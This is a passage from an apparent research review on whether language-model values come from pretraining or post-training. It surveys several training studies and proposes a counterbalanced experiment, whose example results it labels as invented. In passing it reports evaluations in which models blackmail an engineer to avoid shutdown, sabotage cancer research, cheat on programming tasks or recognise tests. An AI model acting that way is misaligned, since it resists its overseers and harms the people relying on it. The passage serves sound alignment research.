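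Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that understands bad behaviour more clearly may be easier to train out of it, as Li and colleagues (2025) had proposed. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the other action, so even those about bad AIs taught the model what a good one would have done. On this account, pretraining supplied the concepts and post-training determined how the model used them, which is recombination. But the two models differed by only six points, and each came from a single run, so the change in their order could be due to chance. However, when the team added the documents about bad AIs only towards the end of base-model training, the increase in bad choices persisted after post-training.

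The timing of the good examples also affects how much of the result we should attribute to pretraining. In one version, they appeared only in the last one per cent of the base model's training, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, this model chose badly 15.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen such text throughout. A modest number of documents shortly before post-training worked nearly as well, much as the shipping-office documents did for Baines and colleagues. So the effect doesn't seem to require a network to form its character early, from the bulk of human writing.

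The models that wrote these documents included GPT-5 Mini and an instruction-tuned Olmo, and their own post-training had presumably shaped how the documents portray a good AI. The experiment shows that a model can acquire a disposition from pretraining text, but part of that disposition came from other models' post-training rather than from human writing.

Tice and colleagues report that extra text about good AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment when the models were later finetuned on harmful material, though the improvement survived further training on harmless material. OpenAI has since run a follow-up with the same documents.

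A rough calculation suggests why the protection failed. The documents cut the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 per cent, which lowered the odds of a bad choice from about 0.82 to 1 to about 0.10 to 1. That is a factor of about eight, or three bits. If each harmful example doubled the odds of a bad character, three independent examples would cancel the improvement, and harmful finetuning uses far more than that. The calculation crudely treats the rate of bad choices as the weight of a single character, but it shows how a small amount of evidence can produce a large difference in behaviour.

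### Starting from random weights

The most drastic change is to remove pretraining. In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) finetuned both pretrained Qwen2.5 models and randomly initialized networks of the same design on worked solutions to mathematics or programming problems. They reasoned that if post-training only unlocks what a model learned in pretraining, the random networks should fail completely.

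They didn't fail. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 14-billion-parameter models solved on a single attempt. The mathematics figures are averages over four competitions, and the programming problems come from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

| Model | Competition mathematics | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no finetuning | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Random weights, then finetuned | 29.0% | 51.0% |
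| 10 billion tokens of general text, then finetuned | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Fully pretrained, then finetuned | 44.8% | 60.3% |

The finetuning datasets had been screened for problems like those in the tests, so memorised answers probably don't explain the scores. The short pretraining in the third row used less than a thousandth as much text as Qwen's own, yet in mathematics it closed 84 per cent of the gap between random weights and full pretraining. It didn't help every model, and it lowered the smallest one's scores. Hassid and colleagues think that where it helped, it gave the network better starting weights and some basic English, not specific knowledge of mathematics.

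This is good evidence that supervised finetuning can build an ability from nothing, but it doesn't show that finetuning does so when it starts from a pretrained model. The pretrained models improved faster early in training and finished ahead, so they were evidently using something they already had.

The later training in this experiment was also very large, at about 100 billion tokens per model, more than twice what Olmo 3 used for all its post-training. A network that started from random weights had to learn to write English as well as solve equations during this stage, so the stage did much of what pretraining usually does, but on a narrower range of text.

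There are stronger reasons to doubt that the result would carry over to values. Mathematics and competitive programming need little knowledge of the world, as Hassid and colleagues acknowledge. A model can learn to solve equations without knowing what a friend is, but it needs that knowledge to weigh honesty against loyalty when writing a friend's reference. The test problems also closely resembled the training problems, whereas a value has to guide choices in situations that the training didn't cover. Random networks trained on only one of the two subjects performed poorly on the other. Pretrained models had similar trouble, so pretraining doesn't guarantee transfer either.

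The same experiment is harder to run for honesty. A randomly initialized network trained on 5,000 honest answers wouldn't learn to write a sentence. To teach it language, researchers would need billions of tokens of conversation about manuscripts, debts, colleagues and so on. The people in those conversations would have characters and motives, so the researchers would be replacing one body of text full of values with another.

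The version with a short pretraining is more promising. An experimenter could pretrain a model on 10 billion tokens of text with little or no sign of a particular value, then measure the amount of later training the model needed to acquire it. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from Olmo 3 after about 13 billion tokens, so a model trained on 10 billion may already be able to represent some character traits. The experimenter would have to check for the value before starting the later training.

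Hassid and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, because a model has to produce some correct solutions before reward can strengthen them, and a random network produces none. The same limit would apply to values. Reward can make honest answers more common only if the model already gives them sometimes, whether because of pretraining or earlier finetuning.

### Values that resist later training

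If pretraining contributes to some values, perhaps only more pretraining can change them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the category "pre-train locked" for such values. They rank four ways of changing a value, from least to most resources required: changing the prompt, having the model reason step by step, supervised finetuning or preference training, and continued pretraining on selected text. They assign each value to the first method in this order that moves it by more than a set threshold, based on typical differences between countries in the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. A value counts as locked if none of the first three methods moves it that far.

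They applied this to ten values in each of two models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Of the 20 cases, only tradition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came out as locked. That value moved by 0.192 with a changed prompt, 0.143 with reasoning, 0.227 with supervised finetuning and 0.093 with preference training.

The "locked" label depends heavily on the threshold. Finetuning shifted tradition by 0.227. Elsewhere in the same results, a shift of 0.240 was too small to count and one of 0.263 was large enough, so finetuning came close to moving tradition far enough. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurements on another dataset to validate their categories, shifts of 0.215 and 0.223 did count. If the threshold was meant to be the same for every value, the 0.227 shift would also have counted under the validation standard, and tradition would not have been labelled locked.

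The validation reports a perfect match for the locked category, but that category contained only one value, which again resisted change. The repeat covered prompts, reasoning and preference training but omitted supervised finetuning, which had moved tradition the most. Of the five values predicted to require finetuning or preference training, the prediction held for only one, mostly because changing the prompt was enough to move the others. That should make us cautious about any claim that a value can't be moved by simpler methods.

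The main results include no continued-pretraining run, so they do not test the proposal's central claim that continued pretraining would succeed where the other methods failed. Tradition is therefore locked only in the sense that a few particular attempts to move it fell short. A larger dataset, a higher learning rate or finetuning all the weights might have worked.

The results also do not show that the resistance comes from pretraining. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned, and Zhang and colleagues treat everything in its weights as a single "prior", whether it came from pretraining or from alignment. Qwen's own post-training could have established the model's attitude to tradition. Applying the same finetuning to the corresponding base model would help show whether it did.

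Continued pretraining might change a value that another stage of training created, so a successful run wouldn't show where the value came from. Continued pretraining also usually involves more text and larger changes to the weights than finetuning, and those differences alone might change the value. A fair comparison would match the two methods on the number of tokens, the learning rate and the share of weights that can change. If continued pretraining on documents still changed the value and finetuning on demonstrations didn't, that would show that the form of the training matters, but researchers would still have to examine earlier checkpoints to learn when the value first appeared.

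## Comparing how long elicited and new dispositions last

Researchers can compare how long two equally strong dispositions survive later training, one that the base model already supported and one that it had no example of. If post-training works by selection, the supported disposition should last longer, and a model that loses either one should drift back towards the behaviour that pretraining favoured.

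The reasoning is that a supported disposition relies on machinery the network also uses to predict many other kinds of text, so later training tends to preserve that machinery. A newly built disposition relies on recent weight changes that may serve no other purpose, so later training can overwrite them with little loss in performance. A construction theorist would expect two equally strong dispositions to last about equally long, whatever the base model could do.

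The prediction needs a qualification, because a base model can support a disposition without favouring it. Training can bring out honesty in a model that usually flatters, but flattery is still the default, and later training may quickly bring it back. An unfamiliar rule about assigning ships' crews has no competing default, and later training on a million conversations about recipes would not contradict it. The rule might outlast honesty for that reason alone, so the comparison is fair only if later training opposes both dispositions equally.

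### Half-life and savings

One measure of durability is a half-life, the amount of washout training that halves the disposition. Let *D*(*t*) be how often a model shows the disposition after *t* washout examples, and let *C*(*t*) be the same figure for a control model that had the same washout but never learned the disposition. The model's lead is

*L*(*t*) = *D*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)

and the half-life is the smallest *t* at which *L*(*t*) = *L*(0)/2. Suppose a model trained to be honest tells the truth 80 per cent of the time and the control does so 40 per cent of the time. After 1,000 examples of recipe writing, the figures are 65 and 45 per cent. The lead has fallen from 40 points to 20, so the half-life is 1,000 examples. Without the control, it would look as if the model had lost only 15 of its 40 points.

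Two dispositions that look equally strong may differ in how much training it takes to remove them. A model that acts honestly 99 per cent of the time has odds of 99 to 1, while one that does so 99.99 per cent of the time has odds of 9,999 to 1. A test with 100 questions would hardly tell them apart. But if each training example of dishonesty halved the odds, the first model would reach even odds after about seven examples and the second after about 14. Experimenters therefore need to match dispositions on the probabilities the model gives its answers, or on tests hard enough that neither disposition produces a score near 100 per cent.

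The other measure is how much faster the model relearns the disposition once it has gone. Psychologists who study memory call this savings. If the washed-out model needs *n*(again) examples to get back to its original level, and the control needs *n*(control) examples to reach that level for the first time, then

savings = 1 − *n*(again)/*n*(control)

If a model needs 100 examples and the control needs 1,000, the model has savings of 0.9. The washout must then have left much of the disposition in the weights, even though the model no longer acted on it.

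Savings are easy to misread when one disposition was easier to learn than the other. If the control learns honesty in 20 examples and the washed-out model relearns it in 10, the savings are only 0.5. An invented rule might take 2,000 examples the first time and 200 the second, for savings of 0.9, even though the model needs 20 times as many examples to relearn the rule as to relearn honesty. The selection view predicts that honesty will take few examples to relearn. It is also consistent with the low savings, because pretraining had already taught both models most of the disposition. Researchers should therefore report both counts along with the savings.

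The result also depends on whether the washout is neutral or conflicting, and conflicting examples are not neutral even when they are evenly balanced. In one version of the shipping-office experiment, Baines and colleagues finetuned models on a set of decisions in which a tenth favoured the Charter, a tenth favoured profit and the rest fitted both. If each decision simply multiplied the odds of one motive over the other, the two tenths would cancel. Instead, the motive taught by the documents weakened, whether it was the Charter or profit. Perhaps the models learned to imitate a clerk who follows each rule some of the time.

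### The argument from compression

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, gave an early theoretical reason to expect relapse towards the pretrained default, a tendency they call elasticity. Their argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because text to which the model assigns a higher probability can be stored in fewer bits.

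They then imagine one model compressing three datasets together: a large one for pretraining, *D*₁, a small one for alignment, *D*₂, and a still smaller one for some later finetuning, *D*₃. They derive how much worse the model compresses the first two as *D*₃ grows. Up to a constant factor,

(rate of loss on *D*₂) ≈ *k* × (rate of loss on *D*₁), where *k* = |*D*₁|/|*D*₂|

For Olmo 3, *k* would be about 130 if all its post-training counts as alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with the alignment data as the weak spring. Pulling on the pair stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

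If this is right, it supports the prediction about durability. A disposition that pretraining text often displays is learned partly from the large dataset, so it should wear off more slowly than one that appears only in the alignment data.

But a difference in dataset size can't produce this result by itself. Suppose pretraining text and alignment examples never overlapped, and the model gave every text a probability equal to its share of the combined data. Adding one per cent more data would then lower the probability of every old text by about one per cent, whichever dataset it came from. The factor *k* comes from further assumptions about how probability is spread over the text, and Ji and colleagues call the main one the chief limitation of their theory.

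The argument also leaves out the order of training, since the imagined model compresses all three datasets at once. Real models see the alignment data last, and recent examples can have an effect far out of proportion to their number. In one case, 164 examples totaling about 45,000 tokens (or 80,000, by another count in the paper) reversed a motive that Baines and colleagues had taught through 190 million tokens of documents.

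Ji and colleagues tested two consequences of elasticity. One is that models resist alignment. To show this, they finetuned Llama models and saved snapshots along the way. They then trained an earlier snapshot on a later one's answers, which continues the alignment, and a later snapshot on an earlier one's answers, which undoes it. Undoing it gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two kinds of training also used different answers as targets, so the loss may have been lower because the earlier snapshot's answers were easier to predict.

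The other experiment by Ji and colleagues concerns what they call rebound. They trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies to risky questions, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started out better, fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had come close to their pretrained state. The initial decline was also faster in larger models, among three sizes of Qwen, and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model.

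Surprisingly, the better-trained models ended up worse, and starting from a higher point wouldn't explain that. But the negative examples themselves made the models worse, so where the decline levelled off may reflect those examples more than the pretraining. Giving the same negative examples to the base model would have helped separate the two effects. The positive training may also have taught the models to write reviews with a clear verdict, so the negative examples only had to reverse that verdict. Larger models and later checkpoints may simply learn faster from any data.

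Pretraining text contains many positive and negative film reviews, and plenty of both safe and unsafe advice. So these experiments test which way a model relapses, and they don't compare a disposition that pretraining supports with one that it doesn't.

### Documents followed by reasoning training

OpenAI's follow-up to the alignment pretraining study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), used a much heavier washout. It describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about AIs behaving well (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and the third on neither. All three then had supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, with no safety training.

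On Tice and colleagues' own scenario questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with the model that had read about good AIs first and the one that had read about bad AIs last. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, which were less like the documents. In its summary, which is more pessimistic than these results, OpenAI says the effect of the bad documents tends to disappear after reasoning training.

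The chat tests gave a stranger result, because both sets of documents left the model at least as well behaved as the version without them. These tests included a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, and real conversations chosen because they tend to elicit deception. The two sets had similar effects on all but two of the tests. On one of those two, which measured concern for human wellbeing, the documents about bad AIs helped more. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as programming problems it can pass only by cheating, the average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly.

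If the documents had selected a character, stories about treacherous AIs should have made a treacherous assistant more likely. OpenAI suggests instead that both sets made alignment more salient to the model, which may have helped it learn good conduct during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their model trained on extra text about bad AIs improved so much in post-training. OpenAI says the documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests.

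Stories and news articles about AIs may never have changed what the model did as a programming agent. If so, there was no effect on agentic behaviour for reasoning training to wash out, and its half-life is undefined. The result would then be about how far the disposition spread and would have little to do with how long it lasted.

### A constitution followed by harmlessness training

Two months later, Anthropic reported much better persistence. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that live up to it. One test was a fictional scenario in which an AI can avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. Training on a large set of documents, with an emphasis on the stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

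To see whether such gains last, the team prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary supervised finetuning. The other three first trained on the constitution documents. One of these then trained on the same ordinary data, another on high-quality examples of harmless conduct, and the third on answers to questions about the model's values. All four then had reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the more aligned versions stayed ahead throughout this stage, both in avoiding misconduct and in behaving admirably.

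The reinforcement learning used environments that reward harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents and wasn't a washout in the usual sense. It gave the baseline a chance to catch up, and the team chose these environments because they seemed the most likely to reduce misconduct. The baseline still didn't catch up, which shows that the documents contributed something this training didn't supply. The result doesn't show whether the lead would last under training on unrelated tasks or training that rewards misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues say they wouldn't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

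Anthropic didn't run the neutral version of the test in more recent work either. In August 2026, it reported on a project to automate this kind of alignment training and acknowledged that it hadn't tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Kutasov and colleagues also have evidence about what a model reverts to. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of AIs, often from science fiction. In a test that tempts an AI to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that an older default remains underneath the trained character. However, the model's weights were the same under both names, so no training had worn off. Someone who thinks training builds values could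 say that it had built a good disposition but tied it too closely to one name.

According to Baines and colleagues, a related study by Cho and colleagues (2026) found that constitutional midtraining helped in several settings, but that its effects were weaker when models had to resist active pressure or conflict after supervised finetuning.

### Concern for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report the clearest case of a disposition wearing off. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on roughly 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports that present animal welfare as part of competent decision-making, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on general instructions unrelated to animals.

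The test has 26 questions, and another language model grades each answer on up to 13 criteria, such as whether it proposes ways to reduce harm.

| Unrelated examples since the animal training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Neutral training on a few thousand short conversations removed almost all of the documents' lead. The lead halved well before 2,500 examples, and if it shrank at a steady rate over that period, its half-life was about 1,000 examples. By 5,000 examples, the lead was no longer statistically significant.

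This half-life is for the difference between two teaching methods, and the concern for animals itself could fade faster or more slowly. Both scores rose in the second half of the washout, and the model taught by questions and answers gained 10 points from instructions that never mentioned animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the form of the later examples caused this. In a separate experiment, general instruction training also raised a base model's score from about 10 per cent to between 17 and 20. Training a copy of Llama on the same 5,000 examples, but without the animal training, would show whether 52 per cent reflects any remaining concern for animals. It would also help establish the direction of relapse, since the two models converged on a score well above where one of them had started, which doesn't look much like a return to an old default.

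Another of their experiments did use a control, a model trained on documents about urban density. The model trained on animal documents, which never mentioned people, showed more compassion towards people than the control did, and the difference remained after instruction training. Some of the broader effect may therefore outlast the narrow one, although the test of compassion towards people had only 15 questions.

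The kind of washout also mattered. Supervised finetuning on general instructions greatly reduced concern for animals, but reinforcement learning that rewarded generally helpful answers did not. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the first result conflicts with that of Tice and colleagues, whose improvements survived supervised finetuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the conflict, because they taught models that were already assistants. But the models in this comparison started from the base version of Llama, so that explanation doesn't seem to fit. The order could still matter in the question-and-answer experiment, which started from an assistant.

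### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

The last of these studies taught values through reward, with no documents. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under strain, such as a user demanding a definite diagnosis. These conversations made up 5 per cent of a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit than a model that had the same amount of standard training.

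They then finetuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, a conflicting washout. For comparison, they gave the same finetuning to a model that had received no reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
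| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the one trained on the traits kept much more of its good conduct in other areas. On the selection view, its well-established good character made it harder for training on bad advice to bring out a malicious one. Jagadeesh and colleagues lean towards something like this when they write about how deeply a persona is entrenched.

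However, the two models differ in more than their traits, since only one had been through a long reinforcement learning run. The researchers acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have the same effect. They had already trained a model with the same amount of standard reinforcement learning, which could have settled the question, but they used it only in their other tests.

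In one of those tests, they told the models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. The standard model's average score across five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when the prompt described a careful and helpful adviser, so the trait-trained model hadn't simply become less responsive to instructions. This comparison rules out reinforcement learning in general as the explanation. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so the result shows resistance to instructions and can't be used to estimate a disposition's half-life.

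In a shorter account of their study, Jagadeesh and colleagues note that they did no synthetic document finetuning beforehand. The study is therefore a useful contrast with OpenAI's midtraining experiment, in which documents had no clear effect on agentic tests. The contrast doesn't show that reward instils values more durably than documents do, because the experiments also differed in what they taught and in the training that followed. Jagadeesh and colleagues taught conduct in difficult conversations and then applied a small amount of harmful finetuning, while OpenAI used stories about AIs, followed by a full course of reasoning training.

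### Why the comparison is still missing

Testing the selection view's prediction requires at least one unfamiliar disposition, and these studies hardly offer any.

| Study | What it compared | An unfamiliar disposition? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | More and fewer positive examples | No | Amount of data, starting strength |
| OpenAI | Documents about good and bad AIs | No | Whether the behaviour was good or bad, starting strength |
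| Kutasov and colleagues | Models with and without constitution documents | No | Training stages, amount of data, starting strength |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Documents and question-answer pairs | No | Amount of data, starting strength, format |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | A model trained on traits and one with no reinforcement learning | No | Training stages, amount of data |
| Baines and colleagues | The Charter and profit | Partly | Length of the rule, how far pretraining favoured it |

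One could instead compare results across studies, such as the rapid loss of concern for animals in one and the persistence of Claude's constitution in another. These two studies differ in almost every other respect that could affect durability, so the contrast is weak evidence, though it seems to favour selection because concern for animals is the less common value in ordinary training.

**Training stage.** A disposition instilled in midtraining has to survive instruction training before anyone tests it, while one instilled at the end of post-training does not. Researchers tend to teach unfamiliar motives through documents in midtraining and familiar ones through demonstrations in post-training, so an effect of training stage can easily be mistaken for an effect of novelty.

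The amount of data is also hard to equalise meaningfully. The model had about 27 times as many tokens to learn from in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents as in their questions and answers (5.12 million against 0.19 million). Matching the token counts wouldn't necessarily have made the comparison fair, because a model can learn much more from a token of one dataset than from a token of another. Kutasov and colleagues got about the same improvement on their tests from 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas as from 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the tests.

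That is a reason to match dispositions on starting strength and let the amount of training vary. In the animal study, the models scored 77 and 40 per cent before the washout began, so one score could fall much further than the other. Even with equal scores, the disposition that took more training may involve larger changes to the weights, which could make it harder to remove, or easier if the changes were fragile. Experimenters would have to measure this effect as well.

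Washout training on conversations may disturb what a model learned from conversations more than what it learned from documents, or it may replace the habits through which the model acts on either. Kutasov and colleagues show that format matters even when the content stays the same. They rewrote documents about the constitution as questions and answers, and models recalled the constitution better after training on the original documents. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. They didn't compare how long each kind of learning lasted.

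None of these studies compares a familiar disposition with an unfamiliar one while matching them on training stage, amount of data, starting strength and format. The shipping-office experiment comes closest. Baines and colleagues taught both motives at the same stage, using the same kind of documents and the same number of tokens, and the two motives started out almost equally strong. But the Charter motive gave way more completely than the profit motive in only one of the two models, and it might wear off sooner even if familiarity made no difference, because the Charter is the more complicated rule. The experiment also mixed the conflicting examples into the training that first brought the motives out, so neither motive had settled before the experiment tested how long it would last.

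## A crossed experiment that would separate the views

Any two values differ in ways other than familiarity. The Charter is longer than the profit rule, and honesty applies to more situations than either. Experimenters can't remove every such difference, but they can cancel them out by counterbalancing. For example, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested whether training helped people spot AI-generated images. The researchers split the images into two sets. One group judged set A before the training and set B afterwards, and another group judged them in the opposite order. If set B were harder, the training would look worse in the first group and better in the second, leaving the average unchanged.

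The same method would work for values if each value were familiar to some models and new to others. None of the studies described so far changes pretraining to arrange this, so the design below is a proposal and its example results are invented.

### Two values that mirror each other

Value A is to send a thing back to where it started, and value B is to send it somewhere it has never been. Suppose a library service has a spare atlas. The northern branch bought it, the harbour branch once borrowed it, and the hill branch has never had it. A librarian who holds A sends the atlas north, one who holds B sends it to the hill branch, and one who holds neither sends it to the harbour branch because that is closest. A caterer with a spare oven and a programmer deciding which file should contain a function face similar choices.

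Both values require the model to use information about a thing's history and make one comparison, so they are about equally complicated. There is also a convenient third option, so researchers can test either value against convenience without involving the other value.

Ordinary text already contains traces of both values, since campaigners ask museums to return statues and curators lend paintings to towns that have never shown them. But every model in the experiment would read the same ordinary text, so these traces couldn't by themselves explain why one model kept a value better than another.

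### Crossing the pretraining with the post-training

Researchers would pretrain identical networks on 100 billion tokens, 99 per cent of them from ordinary web text. The rest would come from stories, letters and forum posts written for the experiment in three versions. In the first, some characters hold A and accept expense or annoyance because of it. The second has the same plots, but these characters hold B. In the third, they hold neither value and move things for ordinary reasons such as cost.

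The third version has to match the others in length and quality, because extra text can change a model's choices whatever its subject. In *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), a Qwen model found the option that protected every party in 22 of 40 scenarios. It found that option in 33 scenarios after further training on text about the linked welfare of people, ecosystems and AI, and in 17 after training on the same amount of similar text about other subjects. The drop from 22 to 17 could be chance, but the comparison makes it unlikely that extra training on thoughtful prose alone produced the improvement.

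Every model would next get the same general assistant training. The researchers would then train one copy of each model on demonstrations of A and another on demonstrations of B, and keep a third copy, trained on neither, as a control. The demonstrations would cover only some kinds of situation, such as libraries and kitchens, so that the tests could use others. Finally, all the copies would get the same washout training. The table gives invented results for how often each model then acts on the value it learned in post-training.

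| Characters in the pretraining text | Post-trained on A | Post-trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Hold A | 70% | 40% |
| Hold B | 38% | 72% |
| Hold neither | 55% | 57% |

In the matched cells, the pretraining characters hold the value that post-training teaches. In the mismatched cells, they hold the other one. The effect of familiarity is the difference between the two averages:

(70 + 72)/2 − (40 + 38)/2 = 71 − 39 = 32 points

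Suppose A were easier to learn and scored 10 points higher wherever it was taught. Both figures in the A column would rise by 10, so each average would rise by 5 and the effect would still be 32. If stories about B produced a better network, that whole row would rise and the effect still wouldn't change. This works only if no score is near 0 or 100 per cent, where there is little room for further differences.

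The bottom row shows where the 32 points come from. A mismatched model has read about characters who hold a rival value and none who hold the taught one, and either fact could weaken what it learns. Models that read about neither value average 56 per cent, so reading about characters who hold the taught value adds 15 points, and reading about characters who hold its rival removes 17.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, made a similar comparison entirely within post-training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer survey questions as most Democrats or most Republicans would. Later stages either kept this preference or reversed it. They then tested how stable the result was by finetuning the models on the other party's answers.

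What a model learned earlier can affect how firmly it holds its present preference. Among models with three stages of training, those that had kept one preference throughout switched sides on an average of 26.5 per cent of questions, compared with 42.5 per cent for those that had started neutral and 72.5 per cent for those whose preference had been reversed. The gap between kept and reversed preferences was 46 points for these models, but only 13 for models with two stages.

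Part of the gap probably comes from relearning, because the final test pushed the reversed models back towards what they had learned first. The groups also weren't matched for strength of preference. In the proposed experiment, the washout should favour neither A nor B. It could use unrelated tasks or, as a harsher test, choices of the cheap third option.

The choice of unrelated task matters too. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training on helpfulness eroded the concern for animals that models had learned in midtraining, while training on code preserved it. This held for two datasets and two training methods. An experiment that used only code might therefore make both values look durable, so researchers should run each kind of washout separately.

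The post-training method could also change the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that a second round of supervised finetuning on an even mixture of answers removed a model's earlier preference, while DPO on an even mixture left the preference nearly unchanged. An experiment that used only supervised finetuning might therefore make pretraining look less important than it would be under DPO.

### How many runs it would take

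Models trained on the same data can turn out differently, because each run starts from different random weights and takes the text in a different order. Suppose that adherence after washout has a standard deviation σ of 10 points between such runs. With *n* runs in each of the four matched and mismatched cells, the standard error of the effect is

√(4 × (1/2)² × σ²/*n*) = σ/√*n*

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5 per cent significance level, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That gives

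*n* = (2.8σ/*d*)² = (2.8 × 10/10)² ≈ 7.8

for an effect of 10 points, or about eight runs per cell. Allowing for the fact that researchers must estimate the spread from the same runs raises this to nine. An effect of 32 points would be obvious with far fewer, whereas an effect of 5 points would take about 32 runs per cell.

Each of these runs has to include pretraining, because eight post-training runs on one pretrained network would all share whatever that network happened to learn and would show little about how pretraining varies. Each pretrained network can supply one copy for A and another for B, so eight runs for each of the three kinds of text would require 24 pretraining runs.

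Using two copies of one network also reduces noise, because if the network is unusually easy to train, both copies benefit and the effect cancels out of the comparison. If the copies' scores have correlation ρ, the number of runs needed is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce eight runs to four.

It might help to pair the pretraining runs as well. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes runs whose weights were identical until step 200, when the researchers inserted a 194-token passage into one of them. The proposed experiment could use the same starting weights and order of ordinary text for all three versions, changing only the planted stories. This would reduce the noise only if the paired runs stayed similar after the stories were introduced, which a pilot could check.

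Eight is still small by the standards of human experiments. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) also crossed early and later training. Its 1,027 participants first learned to sort pictures of bugs by a simple rule or a more complex one, then learned about new bugs with or without an ordered curriculum. Each of the four groups had about 250 people.

### What the planted characters should be like

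Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, have run the closest existing experiment. They pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted a short first-person comment in about a tenth of the documents. The comments are by a character who judges the text by a constitution of 35 articles. They pretrained other models on ordinary text, or added the comments only at the end of pretraining. They then trained all the models on the same 300,000 conversations.

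The test included moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training, such as whether to report faked results for a drug that was saving lives. Models trained on the comments from the start chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained on ordinary text. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, whereas the others ranked learning and creativity highest. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models did worse, but those trained on the comments from the start still did better than the others.

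Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining", which goes beyond their evidence. Nine-tenths of the post-training conversations were general requests, and none was about the dilemmas, so the other models had little opportunity to learn how to handle them. The study also used only one constitution, so the advantage might come from its content instead of the model's familiarity with it. Each variant had only one pretraining run.

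The post-training did vary in one way: it used either answers written in the character's manner or the datasets' original answers. On the dilemmas, the early comments helped only when followed by answers in the character's manner, as the selection view predicts. However, the same language model wrote both the comments and those answers under the same constitution, so they probably shared phrasing as well as values.

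Counterbalancing wouldn't remove this problem. If phrases like "back where it belongs" appeared in both the stories and the demonstrations for A, they would help only the matched models. One language model should therefore write the stories and another the demonstrations, and the researchers should check that the two sets of texts share few distinctive phrases.

Minder and colleagues also placed a special marker before each comment and later used the same marker to introduce the assistant's answers. Matching the marker made little difference, but the proposed stories should leave out any such link, so that post-training has to select the character without this cue.

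The experiment also needs text that describes a value without portraying a person or community that lives by it. An encyclopedia-style article could explain the rule of sending things back to where they started and work through its implications for ovens and atlases. When Minder and colleagues rewrote the comments in the third person or replaced them with summaries, in tests on smaller models, the models followed the constitution hardly better than one trained on ordinary text. This suggests that a voice expressing the value matters, but third-person text is also less like an assistant's answers, so the difference in form could explain the result.

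### What different results would mean

Before interpreting any result, the researchers would need to check that the base model had learned from the planted text. A model trained on stories about people who hold A should be able to continue a new story about one of them correctly. If it can't, a small effect would only mean that the model learned little from the stories.

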